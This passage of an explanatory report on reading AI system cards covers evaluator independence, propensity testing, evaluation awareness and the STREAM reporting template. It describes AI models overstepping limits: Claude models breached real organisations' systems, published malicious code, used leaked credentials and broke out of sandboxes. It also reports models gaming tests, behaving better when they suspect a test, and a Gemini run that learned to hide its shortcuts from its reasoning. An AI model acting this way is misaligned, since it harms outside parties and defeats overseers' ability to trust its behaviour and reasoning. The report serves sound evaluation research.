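Developers have good reasons to want confidentiality, because an evaluator may see an unreleased model, a description of how the safeguards work, or records of embarrassing incidents. A company would share much less with an organisation that might leak this information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. METR had a security breach earlier this year when attackers stole one of its API keys, although the key gave access only to public models.

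A developer that gives an outside tester access may also be able to block publication of the tester's conclusions. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. METR was also free to publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, which is where an outsider's access is most valuable. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It had disclosed the same approval requirement for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

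Payment creates another kind of dependence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and Google DeepMind also pays its testers. Both companies promise that payment does not depend on the findings, but an evaluator that wants another contract still has a reason to be tactful. In its survey reply, OpenAI lists CAISI, AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it, and lists the same three as having no material commercial dependence on it. Neither list includes SecureBio, Irregular or Apollo.

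Donations fund METR, which accepts no compensation for its evaluations and reviews. It does accept free access and tokens from developers, and a company that disliked a report could withhold them next time, so refusing payment removes only part of the dependence. Few organisations could afford to refuse payment. Even METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, lacked the capacity to evaluate GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. If only unpaid groups tested models, many models would probably get no outside test.

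An evaluator's right to publish seems to matter more to readers than who paid for the work, because other experts can check published work for signs of bias. OpenAI does not list SecureBio among the evaluators without financial ties, yet SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 revealed weaknesses that OpenAI's summary left out. METR took no money for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI could legally have blocked some of its conclusions. Ideally, an evaluator would be both financially independent and free to publish.

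A developer can disclose the terms without revealing anything sensitive. The shortest summary of Orchard 3 said only that one outside organisation had helped with the biological tests. With an invented evaluator, a fuller version might read:

> Northgate Biosafety tested a version of Orchard 3 from 3 March, six weeks before release. Northgate had 20 working days, a budget of 2 billion tokens, and access to the model's reasoning and to a copy that did not refuse requests. We paid a fixed fee. Northgate may publish its full report apart from two pathogen names. We asked for one other change, to a description of our filters, and none to its conclusions. Northgate wrote the summary below.

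The sentence about requested changes is the hardest for an outsider to reconstruct. If the developer could not describe a change without revealing a secret, it could still state how many changes it had requested, and Northgate could confirm the number.

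## Reading alignment and propensity findings beside capability results

In outside testing of GPT-5.5, SecureBio tested how much the model could help with dangerous biology, while Apollo Research tested whether it would deceive people or sabotage work when it had a choice. Apollo's tests were therefore propensity assessments. System cards usually put such findings in a chapter on alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developer intends. These chapters can be long and contain many percentages, but they seldom state what result would have been a problem.

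### No bad acts in 1,000 trials

Capability testers want the model's best performance, so they help it with tools, prompts and repeated attempts. Such help, like pressure, changes the ordinary behavior that propensity testers are trying to measure.

One success can be enough to show that a model is able to break into a practice network. A propensity result is a rate, and a low rate takes a huge number of trials to establish. Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 chances to misbehave and sees no bad act. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.3 percent, so the test rules out only rates above 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. (A quick way to get this figure is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

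At a rate of 0.3 percent, a million uses would produce about 3,000 bad acts. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need roughly three million trials with no bad acts.

The same arithmetic applies to capability tests, but it often matters less there, because a model that succeeds at a laboratory protocol once in 1,000 attempts is not much use to anyone. A product with millions of users has a serious problem if its model deletes a customer's files in one of every 1,000 sessions.

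The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which they often don't. Waiting for misbehavior in ordinary sessions would take too long, so testers build situations that tempt the model, for example by making a task impossible to finish honestly. If a model cheats in 3 percent of these situations, that doesn't mean it cheats in 3 percent of customers' sessions.

When there are thousands of records, another AI model usually classifies which acts count as bad. Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders in a September 2026 investigation of its own models, and it advised more caution about absolute rates from a single grader than about comparisons between conditions. A grader that is too strict will probably be too strict with both models in a comparison. The most useful number in an alignment chapter is therefore often the difference between two models on the same test.

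### Five cards compared

The table covers the same five models as the earlier comparison of elicitation. Google DeepMind's card dates from February 2026, xAI's from November 2025, and the other three from spring 2026. Sycophancy, in the last row, means telling users what they want to hear.

| Model | How the developer treated misalignment | Threshold? | Numbers? | Could it have stopped release? |
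|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | An overall judgement of "very low" risk, argued through pathways from misbehavior to catastrophe | A level in words, with no cut-off | On individual tests, not for the overall risk | Yes, if Anthropic had judged the risk too high, but no particular result would have forced this |
| GPT-5.5 | Findings outside the main tracked categories | No | On individual tests | Only at OpenAI's discretion |
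| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Exploratory levels | Levels, but no criteria for accepting the risk | A few | No defined result would have done so |
| Muse Spark | Part of the assessment of loss of control | For loss of control as a whole | On individual tests | Indirectly, by raising the loss-of-control level |
| Grok 4.1 | Scores for deception and sycophancy | No risk tier, though xAI's framework had a limit for one deception test | Yes | On paper, if the model lied in half or more of the test's cases |

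The last row is odd because xAI published much less about its tests than the other four companies, yet it was the only one with a numerical limit on misbehavior that could, on paper, have blocked a release. xAI has since dropped that limit, which was on the MASK test.

Google DeepMind's exploratory levels are closer to capability thresholds than to propensity thresholds. They concern whether a model reasons well enough to undermine human control, and a model could have that ability without being inclined to use it. A reader who finds "misalignment" in a table of results should check whether the developer measured capability or propensity.

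OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical thresholds only for the areas it tracks, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If Apollo had found that GPT-5.5 deceived people twice as often as its predecessor, those thresholds would not have required OpenAI to delay release, though the company could still have chosen to.

There is a reasonable case against fixed limits on misbehavior. Misbehavior rates depend so much on the scenarios tested that a company could meet almost any limit by choosing ones that rarely lead its model to misbehave. A limit would also reward companies for using tests that the model easily recognizes as tests. A developer could avoid some of these problems by committing to a comparative rule, such as delaying a model if it misbehaves clearly more often than its predecessor on an unchanged set of scenarios held by outsiders.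 None of the five cards applied such a rule.

### How Anthropic argues from both kinds of evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its overall rating on eight claims. The first, about capability, is that its models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly. The next two, about propensity, are that the known kinds of misalignment would cause little expected harm and that a severe and pervasive kind that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Later claims concern whether monitoring and other measures would limit the damage.

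Such a catastrophe would require both the ability and the tendency, so evidence that a model lacks either one is reassuring. Propensity evidence becomes more important as models get better. Poor alignment tests hardly matter if a model can't complete a long covert task, but once it can, the developer is relying on those tests and on its monitoring.

Anthropic lists four limitations, each of which would mean the risk is higher than it thinks. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than the tests show, and abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Some misalignment might appear only in particular contexts and be hard to find. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might be more common than Anthropic believes.

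The rating in a later card depends on this argument. Anthropic's September card for Claude Opus 5.5 called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" and referred readers to the August report for the reasons. Its November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 also treats alignment risk as an update to earlier work and keeps the "low" rating. Each card gives the rating and the new test results, but readers need the August report to see how the results lead to the rating.

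### Out-of-bounds behavior in Mythos 5.2

One of the clearest propensity results in the November documentation comes from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the model. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

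The fall from 39 percent is too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size, so it supports the view that Anthropic's recent models break out of bounds much less often than Mythos 5 did. The gap between 3.1 and 3.3 percent is negligible, since it would be 31 cases against 33 if each model were tested on 1,000 scenarios. It gives no reason to think that Mythos 5.2 improved on Opus 5.5.

It is harder to decide whether 3.1 percent is acceptable. Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose, so the rate behind proper barriers should be lower. But companies run these models in a great many sessions, and even a hundredth of that rate would mean about 300 cases per million. The overall rating of "low" does not follow mechanically from the figure. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the rating but complains that such judgements are still "a function of vibes", since Anthropic gathers a lot of data,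 sees the numbers go up somewhat, and then decides.

### Google's training error

Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon covers misalignment at much greater length than the Gemini 3.1 Pro card did. Its loss-of-control section starts on page 63 with assessments against Critical and Tracked Capability Levels. A separate alignment assessment starts on page 90 and includes "specification gaming", which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. This separation makes it easier to tell findings about ability from findings about conduct.

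The most useful disclosure came in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a blog post that accompanied the model. It described a mistake in a training run. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model writes before it acts. This gave the model an incentive to stop writing about shortcuts as well as to stop taking them.

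Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. A developer who counted only the shortcuts discussed openly would have reported a large improvement in behaviour, even though much of the change was in whether the model mentioned its shortcuts. Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

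Most alignment chapters draw on the model's written reasoning. If a card reports that a model rarely planned to deceive anyone, the reader needs to know whether training put pressure on the text in which such plans would appear. No outsider could have worked that out from Google's test scores. Other developers could usefully add a sentence to their cards on whether they found such an error, even if they found none.

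Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its own grading. The first finding is encouraging, but its strength depends on how many tests there were and how realistic they seemed to the model.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is in both capability tests and propensity assessments. In a capability test, a model that recognises it is being tested might do badly on purpose, and its low score would then hide a dangerous ability. In a propensity assessment, the model might behave better than it otherwise would.

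Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 card reports how often a model's awareness of being tested was connected to its choices, as *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity went through each record of an automated behavioral audit, and a judge then scored the record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of records, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

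AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, a much higher figure than Anthropic's. The figures are compatible because AISI counted how often the model considered this possibility, while Anthropic counted how often it seemed to affect the model's behavior. The two also used different tests. Quoting either figure simply as the model's "evaluation awareness" would be misleading.

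Suspicion could matter a lot in the earlier example of 1,000 trials without a bad act. If the model suspected a test in 960 of them and behaves differently when it is suspicious, only the other 40 are evidence about its conduct in real use. Forty trials without a bad act rule out only bad-act rates above about 7 percent, whereas 1,000 ruled out rates above 0.3 percent.

That is the pessimistic case, because a model can also suspect a test without changing its behavior, as Anthropic asks of Claude in the document that describes its intended character. The important question is how much suspicion changes behavior, and cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of this, not even whether awareness makes the model act better or worse. Anthropic did acknowledge that Mythos 5.2 voices suspicion more often than the company's other recent models, and that this makes its real-world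 behavior harder to predict.

An outsider made a rough attempt at the missing measurement within two days of the release. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts a model to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated 34 percent of the time without the line and 7 percent with it. The line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 percent of the time without it and 53 percent with it.

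The post calls its findings "very tentative", and the chart covers one artificial environment. But the experiment is simple, and Anthropic could run a better version across its whole audit. If the drop held up, readers would have to treat the good results in the 5.2 card as describing how the model behaves when it thinks it is being checked. If the drop disappeared, the 43 percent would be much less worrying.

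### The earlier cards and the intrusions of 2026

Alignment chapters predict how models will behave, and in summer 2026 readers could check some of those predictions. On 24 July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of its new Claude Opus 5 as "very low", the same as for Claude Fable 5. Six days later it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, and in August it found a fourth.

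All four cases came from exercises by the same outside partner. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. An assessment Anthropic published in September identified two problems in the models' conduct. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task.

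| Model | What Anthropic reported at or near release | What it reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | "Very low" overall risk | In four runs, it attacked a real company that it took for the exercise's fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Behavior "roughly comparable" to Claude Opus 4.8. "Very low" risk for Fable 5, its public counterpart | It published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
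| Claude Opus 5 | "Very low" risk, with no new concerning properties | No incident, but it took harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of simulated replications, against about 80 percent for Mythos 5 |

The other two incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model.

Anthropic had reported some behavior of these kinds in the cards. In a business test, Fable 5 described price fixing as unethical and then talked itself into doing it, and Mythos Preview recklessly searched for users' credentials. A careful reader could have learned from those passages that the models sometimes rationalised and overreached, but not how far they would go. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

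The comparison with Opus 4.8 is the most troubling entry. Anthropic based it on the behavior tests in its June card, but three months later Mythos 5 did much worse than its successors on tests designed around the incidents. Anthropic attributes this to never having run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Even a thousand trials without misbehavior can bound the rate of misbehavior only in the situations they cover.

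Rates from different exercises show how much the setting can matter. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of hacking exercises in which a model might have reached the internet. The three incidents it found came from six runs, or about one in 23,500. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of an AISI exercise in which internet access had deliberately been left on. That is 21 percent, though with so few runs the true rate in that exercise could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. The two figures cover different models and degrees of harm, so they can't be compared exactly, but nobody could have predicted the second from the first alone.

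Anthropic also had to withdraw its July explanation that the incidents were closer to operational failures, which it had based on the models repeatedly writing that the internet they had reached was simulated. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

Investigators later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1 percent of it that way. The investigators then replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged in 88 percent of these replays that the target might be real, up from 11 percent without the added signs, but it continued with out-of-bounds actions about as often. Telling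 the model outright that the system was live did stop it from publishing the package by the original route. Anthropic found no sign that the model was knowingly dishonest, and found no attempt to conceal what it had done in any of the four incidents.

So a model's belief that a situation is only a test can accompany worse conduct as well as better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in other companies' models. It recommends that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. For readers of system cards, this means giving little weight to a claim that a bad result is excusable because the model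 thought nothing was at stake.

Anthropic's ratings may have been more defensible than the table suggests. They concern catastrophic harm, and the models were in hacking exercises with their usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the safeguards on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Even so, its card of 1 September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the risk from "very low" to "low", which Anthropic attributed to greater uncertainty after the incidents. That uncertainty already existed in July, when nobody had yet looked through the records. Anthropic regularly runs these exercises before release, so it may already have had some of the evidence when it wrote the earlier cards.

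Newer models do better on the replications. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether to credit improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. Some evidence supports training, since Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in the replications only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the replications can't show what either model would do on a real network.

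Anthropic has added tests modelled on the incidents, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. The Mythos 5.2 card has a section on whether the model will publish harmful material to public software repositories, as Mythos 5 did. These tests should catch a repeat of those failures, unless the model recognises them as tests. Anthropic expects its tests to still have other gaps.

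## Grading a document against a reporting template

A reporting template gives readers the same questions to ask of a system card. Without one, two people can disagree about whether a card gives enough detail because they had different questions in mind. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, is a particularly thorough template for tests of dangerous capabilities and covers chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers can use it to write that part of a system card, and readers can use it to grade it.

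### The 28 criteria

STREAM has eight authors, most of them from GovAI, Stanford University, METR and SecureBio. The three lead authors each drafted a version based on an older checklist, then combined the drafts. They took comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and had five people try a nearly final version on two system cards.

The result is a list of 28 criteria in six groups. For each criterion, a card gets half a point if it meets a stated minimum, and a full point if it also gives all or most of the details on a further list. The table shows one example from each group.

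| Group | Criteria | Example of a minimum | What full credit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | A sample question and answer, redacted if necessary | Whether the question is typical of the test |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions the model answered | If these came from a longer test, its length and how the developer chose them |
| Model elicitation | 3 | A list of prompting methods, tools and scaffolding | A detailed description, with limits on time or tokens |
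| Model performance | 3 | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How many people took the test, and their qualifications | How the developer recruited them |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance, in public or with a credible third party |

A card that meets only part of a criterion's minimum requirement scores zero on that criterion. This happens, for example, if it explains how the developer recruited its human experts but not how many there were. The template gives half points to recognise an effort to be open, but by the template's standard, a card is detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

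Developers can withhold hazardous details without losing points if they share the details with an independent third party and publish its statement. A developer that writes only "we omitted this for security reasons" gets no credit for the missing item.

STREAM graders don't count information in other documents. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to an earlier report for details of its tests, and a grader would have to ignore that report. Readers who have to collect the evidence from several places can easily miss some of it, though the rule seems harsh when the other document is linked.

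The criteria on interpreting results cover the developer's judgment as well as the test. A developer is expected to report how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, because some companies had allowed only hours or days. It should also report whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant, and how much the model might improve in the next three to six months as elicitation gets better. In the paper's invented example of a good answer, three of the eight people on a safety team dissent, and the company explains in the card what each objection was and what it did in response.

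STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A worthless test could get full marks if the card gave readers enough information to see that it was worthless. STREAM therefore warns against using its grades to judge whether a model is safe.

The criteria are not meant to be sufficient for uplift trials or red-teaming, though an appendix has some early advice on reporting trials. For example, it recommends describing the participants' experience with AI and what the researchers did to stop the control group from using AI outside the laboratory. STREAM says that extending the criteria to cybersecurity or AI research should be fairly straightforward, but no extension or second version seems to have appeared.

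### Grading a two-sentence entry

Suppose the developer of the imaginary Orchard 3 published this about its biological test:

> We tested Orchard 3 on laboratory troubleshooting questions that biologists wrote for us. It answered 52 percent correctly, fewer than human experts did, so the test gave us no cause for concern.

This sounds reasonable, but on eight of STREAM's criteria it would earn half a point out of eight. The half point is for giving a score. The developer could earn all eight with an entry like this:

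> We gave Orchard 3 all 100 questions in our virology troubleshooting test. Each question needs a short written answer, which three biologists marked right or wrong by majority vote. One question describes a gel on which no DNA is visible, even in the reference lane. The correct answer is that nobody added the dye. This question is easier than most of the others, which involve specific viruses and are not safe to publish. We tested the release version with its refusals removed and its filters off. On harmless biology questions, this version scores about the same as the public one. On the virology test, it averaged 52 percent over ten runs (95 percent confidence interval: 42 to 62). We report the average because a novice would need reliable advice. Sixteen virologists with doctorates, whom we recruited at two universities, averaged 61 percent. Before testing, we set 61 percent as our level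 of concern, because a model that matches virologists could replace an expert adviser. We treat a score clearly below 61 as strong evidence that a model cannot replace one.

| Criterion | Points for the short entry | What a reader learns from the long one |
|---|---|---|
| 1(ii): What result would be evidence of the ability, or of its absence? | 0 | The cut-off was 61, and the developer chose it before seeing the score |
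| 1(iii): Is there a sample question? | 0 | What "troubleshooting" means here, and that most questions are harder than the sample |
| 2(i): How many questions? | 0 | The score is based on 100 questions, and the developer left none out |
| 2(ii): What kind of answer? | 0 | The model could not have guessed from a list |
| 3(i): Which version? | 0 | Trained refusals did not lower the score |
| 4(i): What was the score? | 0.5 | 52 is an average, not the best of ten runs |
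| 4(ii): How uncertain is it? | 0 | The true score could be as high as 62 |
| 5(i-a): Who were the human experts? | 0 | They were 16 virologists, not, for example, biology students |

The longer entry shows that the short entry's conclusion, "no cause for concern", was too strong. The developer's cut-off for concern is 61 percent and the confidence interval extends to 62, so the test can't rule out that Orchard 3 is as good as the virologists. Readers of the short entry couldn't have discovered this, because it gave neither the cut-off nor the number of questions.

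The developer could end the long entry with "the test gave us no cause for concern" and still get eight points, because STREAM doesn't mark down a bad inference, but a reader can now spot the mistake.

Graders might differ on this example. A lenient grader could give the short entry half a point on criterion 1(ii), reasoning that "no cause for concern" implies that the developer treats a low score as strong evidence of safety, while a strict grader would want the developer to say so.

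### Three system cards from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues used the STREAM checklist to grade the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose one card each from companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks and had published enough about their tests to grade. These were therefore among the most detailed cards available. All three came out before STREAM, so a low grade doesn't mean that a company ignored it.

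Two analysts independently graded most of the tests and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then met to settle disagreements and took a majority vote in the few cases where they could not agree. They had less time for the Gemini card, so only one analyst graded it before the group discussed it. They also sent their grades to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them.

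All three graders had helped write STREAM, so their paper can't show whether outsiders would apply the criteria the same way. But they published the reason for each grade, so readers can dispute the grades one by one.

Each criterion received the best grade that any test in any of the three cards had earned on it. Eight criteria were fully met, eight were partly met, and seven were not met.

Entries for individual tests scored lower than this combined result. In OpenAI's o3 card, the entry on ProtocolQA met at least the minimum for 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, and the entry on a set of long-form biological questions did so for 8 of 22. The best entry in the Opus 4 card met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini card met 5 of 19. A company could therefore have improved its card considerably just by copying the best practice of its two competitors.

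The paper reports 28 criteria in STREAM but a total of 23 in its results, probably because some criteria are alternatives. Three apply only if people mark the answers, and three only if an AI model does. Another three apply only if the developer compares the tested model with humans, and two only if it does not. An open-ended test with human markers and a human comparison therefore has 28 − 3 − 2 = 23 applicable criteria. A multiple-choice test needs neither kind of marker, so without a human comparison it has 28 − 6 − 3 = 19, which matches the figure for Gemini.

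The seven criteria that no card met included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the conditions that would have falsified the developer's conclusion. The last matters most for understanding a release decision. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI had some internally, but neither card explained what combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating.

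McCaslin and colleagues illustrate such an explanation with an invented developer that raises a model's risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold. One is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points in an uplift trial. The developer shares the list of conditions with the British and American government institutes before testing.

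Companies may reasonably object that they need to weigh the evidence as a whole. Reed and colleagues accept this, and ask only for an indicative list that a company may depart from if it learns something new. That seems a modest request, since a developer that can't describe any result that would have changed its mind gives readers little reason to trust the test.

Nobody seems to have published a STREAM grading of a 2026 system card, so it is hard to know how far reporting has improved. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra would probably get mixed grades. It gives a human comparison for each of the four main tests of how much the model helps novices. For the protein test, OpenAI used an expert survey, which STREAM accepts when there is no human baseline. But OpenAI does not state how it marked the short answers in two of the four novice tests, so a grader couldn't tell whether to apply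 the criteria for human markers or for AI markers.

### Other templates

Templates differ mainly on how much to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological safety tests, from March 2025, sorts information into three tiers: public, shared among trusted experts, and private. It reflects preliminary thinking across the forum's member companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

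Like STREAM, the forum recommends that reports on benchmarks include one sample question, with hazardous details removed. Reed and colleagues found no sample questions in the three companies' spring 2025 cards, which came out only weeks or months after the forum's advice. Fear of helping terrorists is probably not the whole explanation for the omission, because the companies' own industry body had recommended a safe way to include a question.

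The two templates conflict on elicitation. STREAM calls for a detailed public description, while the forum would share details of scaffolding and fine-tuning only with trusted experts. The forum acknowledges that many experts disagreed with this. It suggests that developers might still publish the hours they spent or the general kinds of tools they used, which would answer some of a reader's questions about a low score.

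The forum also reports an argument that developers should be more open when they say a model lacks a dangerous ability, because such a claim reveals less to an attacker and outsiders have more reason to check it. Secrecy is easier to justify when a model has crossed a threshold.

In *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues used published scores instead of asking developers to fill in a new form. Their software collects the scores from leaderboards and other sources, adds what is known about each benchmark and model, and shows which details are missing. It covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results from benchmarks of all kinds. It flags whether someone could rerun a test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable, but it does not give grades.

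In the database, about 96 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The missing setting was usually the token limit or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. In 180 cases, a developer and an outsider both reported results for the same model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders' entries included about 17 percent of the basic settings and the developers' included none.

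These figures may exaggerate how much developers leave out, because the database may miss settings that appear in a long system card. For the same reason, Evaluation Cards can't replace reading the system card. But they can show disagreements that no single system card would reveal. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than 5 percent, which Reuel and colleagues use as a warning level.

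Several proposals have similar names. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary format for evaluations of general-purpose models. McCaslin and colleagues describe Audit Cards, which record the circumstances of a test, including the evaluator's computing resources, its access to data and whether anyone reviewed its work.

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside testers. SecureBio helped develop it and applies it to every assessment. SecureBio's reports disclose which model versions it had, for how long, and whether the developer paid. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable results, and SecureBio says whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. STREAM has no criterion on payment or on the developer's control over an outside tester's text, so a reader needs something like AEF-1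 to grade that part of a card.

Government bodies have mostly issued guidance, not forms. In the United States, NIST invited comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, until 31 March 2026. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* (2026) on behalf of ten members, including the EU, Britain and the United States. It is aimed at outside evaluators and recommends, for example, that they record each change they make to prompts or scoring, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A reader could use such a record to judge whether more elicitation would have raised the score. The document does not cover how to interpret results, uplift trials or propensity assessments.

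*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a shorter list from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, asks for the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest. It also refers evaluators to a report template from CAISI, the US government's testing centre. The Canadian list is short enough to be useful for a first reading, but vague sentences could satisfy most of it.

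The EU's code of practice includes a Model Documentation Form, but it covers topics such as training data and energy use. For tests of dangerous capabilities, companies follow the list of contents in the code's safety chapter. That list overlaps heavily with STREAM.

### What a form can and can't do

The best argument for a standard form is that it makes omissions visible. Few readers notice when an ordinary system card omits the number of runs, but anyone would notice a blank next to "number of runs" on a form. A form also makes it easier to compare companies, and harder for a company to report confidence intervals only when they look good.

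Medical journals have long asked researchers to report clinical trials according to the CONSORT guidelines, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a model. A doctor who reads two trials of the same drug can therefore expect to find the number of patients and the method of randomisation in both.

A template could also save developers time. Several teams usually write a system card under a commercial deadline, and with a template they don't have to decide each time what to include. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own sample answers and found that many criteria needed only a few sentences.

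The most common worry is box-ticking, where a company could answer every question without saying anything useful, for example by justifying a cut-off with "our experts considered this appropriate". STREAM tries to prevent this by asking for specific facts, such as whether independent reviewers checked the answer key, instead of a general account of how the developer built the test. This works well for facts but less well for justifications, because a grader can check that a card gives one, but deciding whether it is good requires the kind of judgment that STREAM tries to minimize.

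Length is another drawback. The better entry for Orchard 3 is more than five times as long as the original and covers only eight criteria. A full set of answers for a dozen tests could make it hard to find the two results that determined the developer's conclusion. STREAM's remedy is to have the developer state how much each test contributed to that conclusion, and a reader short of time should probably start there.

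A form also can't show which tests are missing. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not cover chemical risk. STREAM grades each test a card reports, so this gap would have little effect on the grade. A developer might raise its average by leaving out a badly documented test.

The total score can also mislead because every criterion has the same weight. A card loses one point if it omits information about the people who marked the answers, and the same if it omits how the developer elicited the capability, though the second omission matters far more when a model scores low. The list of criteria a card failed is therefore more useful than its total.

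Reed and colleagues also expect that reasonable people using the same rubric would disagree with some of their grades. Such disagreement is tolerable when the grades are used to start a discussion between experts, but it would be a serious problem if a fine depended on them.

The Canadian paper says templates can be useful but warns that rigid ones could encourage gaming or limit innovation. STREAM's narrow scope partly illustrates this concern. It suits question sets with an answer key, but OpenAI's most informative cyber test of Astra was a supervised attack on a real browser, which had no question set or average score. A company that reported only what fitted the template would have left that test out. Templates are therefore best treated as a minimum, with room for other information.

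### Who has adopted one

No major developer appears to have committed to STREAM. None of the three American state laws names a reporting template, although California's legislature wrote that "standardized" reporting was needed.

Developers may not adopt voluntary forms unprompted. Reuel and colleagues note that developers have generally been slow to take up documentation they must fill in by hand, partly because it repeats work already done for their system cards. Collecting the information automatically avoids this problem, but software can't extract the reasons for a decision if the developer never wrote them down.

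SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If a standards body adopted a reporting template like STREAM, companies would have to explain how they approached it, but they could still decide not to use it.

A company could also write the template into its framework. Suppose Orchard 3's developer promised to report every biological benchmark according to STREAM. California could then penalise the developer for breaking that promise, and from 2028 the yearly auditor in Illinois would have to check whether the developer had kept it. The auditor would need some knowledge of biology to grade the entries, but not to count the questions or look for a confidence interval.

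## Reconstructing a release decision from the published record

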